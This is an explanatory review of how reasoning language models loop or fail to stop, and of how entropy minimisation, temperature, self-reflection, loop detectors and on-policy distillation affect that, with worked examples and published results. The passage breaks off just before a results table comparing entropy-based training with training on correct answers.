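# Entropy minimisation and self-reflection loops as controls on runaway reasoning in language models

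## Token probabilities, entropy and long chains of thought

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working, often at great length, before answering. This has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming, but a model can also reach the right answer and continue for pages, or reach its length limit without answering. Researchers have proposed two kinds of control. Entropy minimisation makes the model more certain of its choice of the next word, or stops it once its certainty is high. Self-reflection has the model criticise and revise its own work. Neither measures correctness directly, so it is unclear whether they make answers correct more often or only more alike.

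In commercial systems, a long chain of thought can result in an empty reply. Claude Fable 5.2's thinking text counts towards the developer's output limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a small limit can therefore stop before any answer appears.

### Four forms of runaway reasoning

Runaway reasoning is reasoning that continues without improving the answer. Its most visible form is the loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same text or argument. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) describes two examples from a small open model working on a high-school mathematics contest. On a problem about six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, the model counted the possible pairings correctly, then established again and again that each word is a sorted pair, and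 finally repeated one statement endlessly. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it repeated an argument. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again.

In redundant checking, a model keeps confirming an answer it has already settled on. This is harder to spot because each check may be sensible on its own. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it to models not recognising that they have reached a correct answer, or not being able to reliably validate their intermediate conclusions. In drift from right to wrong, a model reaches the correct answer, reconsiders, and ends with an incorrect one. *Know When to Stop* (2026), following earlier work, calls these cases negative flips.

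The remaining form is non-termination, in which the model stops only because it hits a limit. It overlaps with looping, since a model caught in an endless loop cannot reach a conclusion. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) treats this failure as a distinct pathology. But a model that never repeats itself can also fail to finish.

The literature more often calls runaway reasoning "overthinking", which means continuing past the point at which stopping would have given an equally good or better answer. A long chain of thought is not necessarily overthinking, because hard problems can need long working. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes current models as reasoning too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. A control that shortened all reasoning would reduce the excess on simple problems but worsen the shortfall on complex ones.

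### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for the Claude models. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A decoding procedure picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later choices.

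Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature, T, adjusts the distribution before sampling by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values make the most probable token even more likely, and a setting of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding. Google's *Experiment with parameter values* notes that a small amount of variation between runs is still possible at 0.

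A model learns its basic next-token distribution in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 get further training that teaches them to write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before giving a final answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where "verifiable" means that a program can check the answer.

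*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to train a model on problems with known solutions. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem. A verifier compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the positively scored attempts and lowers it in the others. When all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group.

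This reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer after 800 tokens receives the same reward as one after 8,000 tokens and seven rechecks. Designers can add penalties. In their own training of this kind, Zhang and colleagues gave −0.5 to any response from which they could extract no answer, so a trace that never finished scored below a wrong answer. Such penalties discourage non-termination but not redundant checking.

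Verifiable rewards also need a known solution for every training problem. Many questions have no known solution, or have one that a program cannot easily compare with free-form text. Entropy is an appealing substitute in large part because anyone who can run the model can compute it without an answer key.

### Entropy of a token, a trace and a meaning

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

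H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one outcome has probability 1, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A next-token distribution over three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 bits for three tokens. At temperature 0.5, the decoding procedure squares each probability, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and divides the results by their sum, 0.54. The most likely token's probability rises to 0.91, and the entropy falls by more than half.

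| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to reduce entropy, but it never changes which token ranks first. If the correct continuation is a lower-ranked token, lowering the temperature increases the top token's probability relative to the correct one.

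Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at a single point in the text. It varies widely along a trace. It should be close to zero after "7 × 8 =" but may be high at the start of a paragraph, where the model could take several approaches to a problem.

The entropy of a whole trace measures how widely the model's probability is spread over all the complete texts it might write. There are too many of these texts to list, so *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to estimate the entropy from samples. One adds up the token entropies along each sampled trace, and the other takes the negative logarithm of the whole trace's probability. The two estimates agree when averaged over enough samples, but they lead to different behaviour when used as training targets.

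Trace entropy is a sum, so it grows with length. A trace of 1,000 tokens at 0.3 bits each has 300 bits of entropy, while a loop of 10,000 tokens at 0.05 bits each has 500. The loop is less certain by total entropy but much more certain by average token entropy. A control that averages over tokens can therefore misclassify a loop as confident reasoning. Taricco (2026), in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes more generally that low token entropy may indicate "confident reasoning, premature collapse, or overfitting", depending on the stage of training and the test domain.

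Both measures also count differences in wording as uncertainty, so they treat "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as three different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removes that effect. The procedure samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes entropy over the groups. Two answers count as meaning the same if each entails the other. If ten samples give "12" four times, "twelve" three times, "a dozen" twice and "15" once, the entropy is about 1.85 bits over the four strings but about 0.47 bits over the two meanings, which have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. For mathematics, where final answers have a fixed format, simple text-matching rules can do the grouping.

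Average token entropy can be low while semantic entropy is high. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with equal probability at its first token, then generates another 999 tokens with complete certainty. Its average token entropy is 0.001 bits, but if the two methods lead to different answers, its semantic entropy is 1 bit. Someone reading one trace would see almost no sign of uncertainty and could discover the disagreement only by sampling again.

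### Calibration and the confidence assumption

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Expected calibration error, a standard summary, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that band is 20 percentage points. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

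Entropy-based controls depend less on calibration than on discrimination, which is whether a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. If a model is instead 99% confident in its right answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones, it is poorly calibrated, but a threshold at 97% would separate them perfectly.

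Reasoning models in particular may be poorly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) theorises that ordinary pretraining should produce calibration over meanings, at least on questions like those in the training data. The theory requires that the model can in effect predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token. A chain of thought undermines this condition because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. The theory also gives no assurance of calibration for models trained by reinforcement learning, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats it as established that right-or-wrong rewards worsen calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists semantic agreement across samples as an alternative to token probabilities for measuring confidence, but cautions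 that grouping answers by meaning can introduce its own errors.

Entropy minimisation nevertheless rests on a claim about confidence. Agarwal and colleagues state it as an assumption: a model with a fair grasp of a task gets more answers right where its confidence is high than where it is low. The technique comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), proposed choosing the classifier that maximises

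L − λH

Here L measures how well the classifier fits the labelled examples, H is the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets the weight given to H.

They explicitly assumed that unlabelled examples are informative when the classes are well separated. For example, if a spam filter gives an unlabelled message a 50% chance of being spam, its dividing line runs through that message. Penalising entropy pushes the line away, towards a region where few messages lie. If spam and ordinary mail form separate clusters, the line belongs in that region. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) lists a version of the assumption closer to the one now applied to language models. This "self-training assumption" is that a model's predictions, especially its confident ones, tend to be correct.

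Labels provided much of the original safeguard. L tied the classifier to known answers, and Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on labelled examples held back from training. This meant λ could shrink if the unlabelled data misled the classifier. A language model trained on entropy alone has no L. Even for ordinary classifiers, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) warns that a large neural network can satisfy the entropy penalty simply by inflating its confidence on doubtful cases.

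Whether the assumption holds depends on the kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues separate arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, from systematic ones, such as a misconception the model picked up from its training data. Sharpening moves probability towards the answers the model already gives most often, whether right or wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples and scatters the rest across different wrong answers. Sharpening until only the most common answer remains makes it right every time. If it answers another question correctly in 30% of samples but gives one particular wrong answer in 55%, the same operation makes it wrong every time. Semantic entropy falls to zero in both cases, so it cannot be used alone to tell the two kinds of question apart. The benefit of sharpening depends on how many questions are of each kind.

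### Three uses of entropy and two kinds of reflection

Developers can use entropy as a training target, a decoding adjustment or a stopping signal. In training, low entropy is the objective or the reward, and the model's parameters change permanently. A decoding adjustment alters the next-token distribution while the model is writing but leaves the parameters alone. A stopping signal changes neither the parameters nor the distribution. Instead, a monitor tracks the model's uncertainty and, once it falls below a threshold, ends the trace and prompts the model for its answer, which is called early exit. The harm from a bad stopping rule is limited to the traces it cuts short, but a bad training target can damage the model on every later question.

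Temperature, the most familiar decoding adjustment, is becoming unavailable to users of commercial reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the deprecated settings that developers should remove, and Anthropic tells developers to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's warning is a problem for entropy minimisation as a cure for runaway reasoning, because lowering the temperature is the simplest way to lower entropy and can cause looping, which is a form of runaway reasoning.

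Reflection comes in two kinds. In a self-critique pass, the model is given its earlier answer in a separate call, with instructions to review and perhaps revise it. In-trace reflection happens within a single reasoning trace, when the model goes back over a step or tries another approach, often after a word such as "wait". A developer can add, limit or remove a self-critique pass from outside the model, but in-trace reflection is harder to switch off because it is part of how the model has learned to write.

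Current products contain both kinds of reflection. Google says that Gemini 3.8 Flash verifies its work as it goes and can therefore use more tokens on long tasks. Anthropic observed that Claude Fable 5.2, at its higher effort settings in a coding product, started subagents (further model instances that take on part of a task) to review its own work, and cautions that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost. Both kinds of reflection use tokens to look for errors. This checking is redundant when there is no error or when the model cannot recognise the one it has made.

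## Why reasoning models loop or fail to stop

Loops are the easiest form of runaway reasoning to count, because a program can find repeated text without knowing the right answer. Pipis and colleagues class a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. They chose this strict threshold because mathematical working often repeats itself for good reasons. When they instead looked for any 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the looping rate of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected across the models were harmless, such as a long expression copied from one line to the next. However, a strict definition misses cases where a model repeats the same argument in new words.

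### Loop rates on contest mathematics

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. These are the rates with greedy decoding:

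| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within a family, larger models looped less (the number before the "B" gives the parameters in billions). Most of the models were distilled, meaning that a student model learned from text that a stronger teacher model wrote. QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models, yet the smaller student looped more than seven times as often. A student that had learned its teacher's next-token distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, which are differences between the distribution in the training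 text and the one the student learns.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated endlessly that they would now write it in plain text. Cutting off such a loop loses nothing because the answer is already there, whereas a model that loops on a hard problem usually has no answer.

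The chat version of Phi-4, which does not write long reasoning traces, barely looped. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more often because reasoning traces contain far more restating and backtracking for a model to imitate. The two Phi-4 reasoning models, which differ mainly by a light round of reinforcement learning, looped at about the same rate.

### When the easy step is a step back

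To explain how a learning error becomes a loop, Pipis and colleagues consider a point in a solution where the next step can either move the solution forward or be cyclic, such as restating a known fact or starting again from the beginning. Suppose that in the teacher's text the forward step comes next 70% of the time and the cyclic step 30%. Greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities would always choose the forward step.

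Now suppose the student cannot distinguish the correct forward step from four others, and each of the five is correct equally often in the situations it confuses. Restating a fact does not require this distinction, so the student correctly learns a probability of 0.3 for the cyclic step. Training penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's step, so putting the whole remaining 0.7 on one forward step would incur a very large penalty whenever the teacher took one of the other four. The average penalty is lowest when the student spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each forward step 0.14. The cyclic step, at 0.3, is then the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it. If the student returns to the same point, it is likely to pick that step again.

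If the cyclic step has probability p and the student cannot tell n forward steps apart, each forward step gets probability (1 − p)/n. With p at 0.3, two candidates would get 0.35 each, so greedy decoding would still go forward, though perhaps to the wrong one. Three would get about 0.23 each, so greedy decoding would choose the cyclic step and the loop would begin. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but it comes from the student's failure to tell the candidates apart, not from caution.

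Applying different temperatures to the student's distribution shows both why heat helps and where its help ends:

| Temperature | Cyclic step | Right step | Four wrong steps together | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 2.57 |

A higher temperature breaks the loop by making the cyclic step less dominant, but it does not separate the right step from the four that resemble it, because the student gives all five the same probability. However high the temperature, the right step's probability cannot exceed one in six, its share when all six options are equally likely. The teacher gives the right step a probability of 0.7. If every other choice leads back to the same decision, the student at temperature 1 needs about seven attempts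 on average to get past it, and the teacher needs fewer than 1.5.

In this example, entropy minimisation would push the student towards the loop, because it would sharpen a distribution that already favours the cyclic step. The student is too uncertain, with an entropy of 2.51 bits compared with 0.88 bits for the teacher's choice between its two steps. But the teacher is more certain because it identifies the right step.

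Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a small model from scratch to find its way through an artificial network in which the cyclic steps were known exactly. The network had a start point, a hub and five arms, with the goal at the end of one arm. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard move to learn was choosing the right arm at the hub. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, compared with 20% for picking an arm at random. These figures come from the corrected version of the study, for which the researchers fixed a padding error and retrained the affected models.

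In one variant, the training walks sometimes explored a wrong arm. Sampling at temperature 1 raised the model's success rate to 72%, compared with nearly 100% for the process that generated the training walks. The model's walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Shortening the network's arms made the choice at the hub easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

Real traces are harder to analyse because nobody can list every possible next step in a proof. Pipis and colleagues took the trace described earlier, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on the problem about six two-letter words, and cut it just before the final loop. The student and teacher then each continued it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found at least one key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the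 teacher and 8 for the student. These results fit the account well, but they come from a single trace.

### When small errors persist

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the network experiment, each training walk followed one of the five arms, picked at random, to its end and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each arm a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the hub. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.25 for one arm and 0.15 for another, and the errors persisted, so that its top-ranked arm was the same as at the previous visit 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked arm, so the model often repeated the arm it had just tried, and it reached the goal in 44% of walks. With sampling it reached the goal in about 99%.

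Copying its own previous choice cannot fully explain why the model repeated itself, because the second-ranked arm, which greedy decoding never selects, also stayed the same at 60% of consecutive visits. Pipis and colleagues describe the errors as correlated over time and compare them to the trace about numbers divisible by 22, where the model kept restarting and repeating one mistake.

Raising the temperature almost completely fixes the looping here, because the errors are small. At temperature 1, the model's walks were as short as those in its training data. Changing the training data also removed the loops, even at temperature 0. When the researchers made the training walks less likely to re-enter an arm they had already tried, the model reached the goal every time with greedy decoding and never entered an arm twice.

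A long stretch of confused reasoning can make even a stronger model loop. In the divisibility trace, the researchers first had the teacher take over where the student reached its contradiction. In all five greedy continuations, the teacher spotted the mistake and solved the problem. When the teacher instead took over much later, after the student had repeated its reasoning several times and entered its final loop, the teacher looped in all five.

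### Numerical loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that its researchers generated with GPT-5 to provoke loops, which AIME problems don't do especially well. Three hundred involve long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), often to hundreds of decimal places. The other 400 are puzzles that require carefully tracking many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, or a circle of people who each accuse their neighbours of lying. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur.

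They tested open models at three settings that combined a higher temperature with a wider choice of tokens. All three included a mild penalty on repeated tokens. The table gives the share of LoopBench responses that looped for six of the models.

| Model | Numerical, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | Statement, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% | 17% | 15% | 61% | 45% | 4% |
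| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 14% | 11% | 45% | 36% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 24% | 18% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 26% | 18% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45% | 14% | 21% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% | 28% | 39% | 33% | 13% | 9% |

Raising the temperature reduced statement loops in all six models, but it reduced numerical loops much less reliably and doubled their frequency in Phi-4-reasoning. Statement loops are the type most closely tied to reasoning. In base and chat models that do not write long reasoning traces, they occurred in fewer than 3% of responses at the middle setting, while numerical loops were frequent.

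The numerical rates may be somewhat inflated. One published LoopBench item requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes each zero as a separate token would exceed the 500-token threshold even with a correct answer.

The commercial models in the study, all from 2025, did better. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of LoopBench, and the other four looped on 12% to 23%. Most of these loops were numerical. On AIME 2025, only DeepSeek's reasoning model looped, on about one problem in thirty.

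*Circular Reasoning* finds no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the disagreement shrinks when statement loops and numerical loops are counted separately. At the middle setting, statement loops fell from 10% to 5% to 4% as the Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 22% to 26%, so the total barely changed. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, which both teams tested, the total fell with size in both studies. AIME answers are short whole numbers, which give models little reason to produce endless decimals, so the AIME results probably reflect mostly statement loops.

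### Entropy before and during a loop

A statement loop starts before any sentence repeats. *Circular Reasoning* grouped sentences into 200 clusters by the model's internal activations, so sentences with similar content tended to share a cluster. In traces that ended in a loop, the sentences began cycling through the same few clusters while their wording still varied, so a program searching for repeated text would not have detected the loop at that stage.

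Many sentences in this phase express doubt or announce a fresh start, and they tend to open with words such as "But", "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", which appear where token entropy is high. The researchers compared 50 looping responses with 50 that did not loop and found that these words were most frequent just before the repetition began. The model also gave them an unusually large share of its attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one.

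Once the text starts repeating, token entropy falls abruptly towards zero, and the activations for a given word become almost identical from one cycle to the next. *Circular Reasoning* attributes the persistence of loops to models attending heavily to the most recent tokens. When those are all repetitions, the most likely continuation is another repetition. Pipis and colleagues observed the same rise in confidence in both of the traces they examined, and reproduced it in their network experiment by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. With this change, at temperature 0.2, walks returned from the hub to the start an average of 34 times instead of 6, and the success rate halved to 10%.

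Entropy is therefore high as a model enters a statement loop and very low once it is inside. This undermines any control that relies on only one of these signals. A rule based on low entropy can misclassify a loop as confident reasoning, and training that rewards low entropy can itself produce repetitive text. A rule that treats high entropy as a sign of trouble would interrupt ordinary deliberation, because "But" and "Wait" also introduce useful corrections in traces that never loop.

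Some loops do not show the full sequence of a burst of uncertain words followed by a collapse. Numerical loops usually grow out of repeated digits without a preceding burst, and the Phi-4 loops that follow a finished answer involve no obvious impasse. The comparison also does not establish that the uncertain words cause the loop, since a model may simply produce them when it has no new approach to try.

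### Predicting loops and catching them

*Circular Reasoning* tries to use the early phase as a warning. A simple classifier reads the model's activations after each sentence and gives a score, x, for how much they resemble those inside a loop. A running total then accumulates the evidence:

S = max(0, previous S + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning, so the total S grows only when scores stay above r. The system raises an alarm when S has exceeded a threshold for several sentences in a row.

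Across eight models, the method caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, typically 40 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, so a larger share of alarms were correct than would be if loops were rarer. If 50 traces in 1,000 looped, the rates for Phi-4-reasoning (74% detection and 28% false alarms) would give 37 correct alarms and 266 false ones, so about seven in eight alarms would be false.

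Catching a loop that has already started is much easier. *EMO* (2026) describes a check for small Llama models based only on how much new material the text contains. After 4,000 tokens, the check ends the response if the rate of new tokens stays below a tenth of its earlier level for three consecutive 200-token stretches. On a calibration set, it caught 97% of looping responses and stopped no normal ones. It also made a mathematics benchmark run about 12 times faster. Ending looping responses early had a negligible effect on accuracy because they were almost always wrong.

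*Circular Reasoning* also tested inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer as soon as a numerical loop appeared. Between 58% and 80% of the interrupted traces, depending on the model, finished their reasoning within the next 4,000 tokens. These figures count every trace that finished, whether or not its answer was correct.

### Failure to finish in a 2026 system

Repeated text is a poor guide to runaway reasoning in agents, which make many separate calls to a model and to outside tools. An appendix to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) analyses what it calls the runaway loop in Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. In the typical case, the model tries and fails to prove a negative. It searches exhaustively, finds nothing, and cannot conclude that there is nothing to find, so it searches again. Each call looks normal in length, but the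 number of calls keeps growing until the final stretch of reasoning becomes very long or the model hits a limit.

The clearest example comes from tau3-banking, a benchmark in which the model handles banking tasks for a simulated user. NVIDIA ran each of the benchmark's 97 tasks eight times, for a total of 776 attempts. At an intermediate stage of training, 20.9% of attempts hit an output limit, and the researchers classed 153 (19.7%) as runaway loops. After a further training stage, 0.3% hit a limit and one was a runaway loop. Average output fell from about 35,000 tokens per attempt to about 14,000.

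That further stage is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation the student learns from text the teacher wrote. Here the student writes its own attempt, and a teacher specialised in the relevant kind of task evaluates it token by token. As *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sets out for an earlier model in the series, training pushes the student to match the teacher's probabilities in the situations the student itself gets into. The signal for each token is in essence

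log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student has finished its search and writes "Wait". The student gives that word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so the signal is −2.3 and training makes "Wait" less likely at that point. If the student instead ends its reasoning, to which it gives a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives 0.6, the signal is +3.4.

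Training a student on text it writes itself, with the teacher's probabilities as the signal, addresses the gap that Pipis and colleagues identified between students and teachers. A teacher that rarely loops writes few examples of recovering when a loop is about to start, so a student that learns only from the teacher's text gets little practice at this. When the student writes the text, it reaches those points itself, and the teacher's probabilities show it how to avoid the loop. The signal also identifies where in the trace the student should have done something else, which a reward based only on the final answer does not.

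The stage mainly removed the attempts that never ended. On a visual reasoning benchmark, the share of attempts hitting a limit fell from 39.0% to 1.9%. On two benchmarks where almost no attempts had hit a limit before, average length barely changed. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tests a variant of the same technique and reports that gains in mathematics came with shorter answers at every model size. It leaves open whether the shorter answers caused the better solutions or resulted from them.

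Reinforcement learning can discourage unfinished traces more directly, but the effect depends on how training treats responses that exceed the length limit. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes training a coding model for the software company JetBrains. The team gradually reduced the reward as a response approached the limit and discarded any response that exceeded it. A trace that looped until it hit the limit therefore had no effect on training, and the only pressure to finish came from traces that got close to the limit. The −0.5 penalty described earlier would count against the looping trace.

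Kojic and colleagues also compared models almost entirely with greedy decoding, the setting in which Pipis and colleagues found the most looping. On a test of graduate-level science, the reasoning version of the open model OLMo-3-7B scored 29.3%, while its non-reasoning version scored 40.9%. Looping could cause such a gap, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that it did.

### The decision to stop, and how rounding disturbs it

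A reasoning model ends its trace by generating a special marker, so stopping is a next-token choice. NVIDIA found that, in traces that ended normally, the intermediate Nemotron model gave the marker a median probability of 0.99 at the point where it stopped and almost zero elsewhere. In a sample of ten runaway traces, the median of the marker's highest probability was 0.043. After the distillation stage, that median was 0.729 for the same ten cases.

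In two of the ten runaway traces, the end-of-reasoning marker briefly became the most probable token, once with a probability of 0.87. Greedy decoding would have ended the reasoning at that point, but random sampling chose another token and the loop continued. Randomness helps a model leave a loop, but it can also keep the model reasoning when the marker is the most probable token.

Quantisation can disturb this choice. It stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, so the model needs fewer resources to run, but every number is rounded. Most of Nemotron's parameters are in blocks called "experts", only a few of which are active for each token. NVIDIA varied the precision of these experts in the intermediate model. On tau3-banking, the runaway rate was 19.7% without quantisation, 17.9% with 8-bit experts and 28.2% with 4-bit experts. The difference between the first two rates could be chance.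 The increase at 4 bits is harder to attribute to chance, and restoring full precision to other parts of the model did not reduce the rate.

The 4-bit rounding did not appear to damage the model's factual knowledge, since its rate of avoiding false answers on a factual test stayed within about two percentage points. NVIDIA hypothesises that the rounding slightly lowers the chance of stopping at many points, and that the effect accumulates over a long trace. For example, a model with ten chances to stop would miss all of them 2.8% of the time if its probability of stopping at each were 0.3, and 10.7% of the time if that probability were 0.2.

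The distillation stage largely removed this weakness. Before distillation, 4-bit rounding shifted the decision away from stopping in 17 of the 23 normally ending traces that NVIDIA examined. After distillation, rounding shifted the decision towards stopping in 20 of 24. The final model with 4-bit experts produced three runaway loops in 776 attempts.

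## Methods that lower a model's output entropy

Several training and decoding methods deliberately lower token entropy, even though it is close to zero inside a loop. Their designers wanted to raise accuracy, mainly in mathematics and programming, not to stop runaway reasoning. The models they tested also wrote fairly short solutions. Training runs typically capped answers at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, whereas Pipis and colleagues allowed about 30,000 when they counted loops.

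### Entropy as a training target

Agarwal and colleagues tested two training methods and one decoding method. The first training method, EM-FT (entropy minimisation by fine-tuning), needs only problems without answers. The model writes a solution to each problem, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce

H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T

Here H₁ is the token entropy at the first position in the solution, and T is the number of tokens.

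The other training method, EM-RL, is reinforcement learning with an entropy reward in place of the check against a known answer. It has two versions. EM-RL-token gives each solution the reward

−(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

EM-RL-sequence gives it

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token it actually wrote at the first position. These are the two estimates of trace entropy described earlier, with the sign reversed, and they score individual solutions differently. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. EM-RL-token deducts 0.47 bits whichever one the model writes. EM-RL-sequence deducts 0.15 bits for the likely token and 3.32 for the unlikely one. Agarwal and colleagues expect the sequence version to suit short problems with a few plausible approaches, and the token version to suit long chains of thought in which a model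 could get lost.

EM-FT and EM-RL can also push the same model in opposite directions. Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 40%, and the diagram leads to much more certain steps. EM-FT lowers the entropy of each choice separately, so it favours algebra because the model already picks it more often, whereas EM-RL compares whole solutions and can favour the diagram because the steps after it are more certain.

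Both EM-RL rewards are sums, so each further uncertain token lowers them. The EM-RL-token reward would therefore be higher for the 1,000-token trace in the earlier example than for the 10,000-token loop, while a reward based on average token entropy would be higher for the loop.

### Results beside training on correct answers

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on 35,000 mathematics problems, and a related model on 25,000 programming problems. They compared the entropy methods with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and with two reinforcement learning algorithms that used correct answers, GRPO (described earlier) and RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

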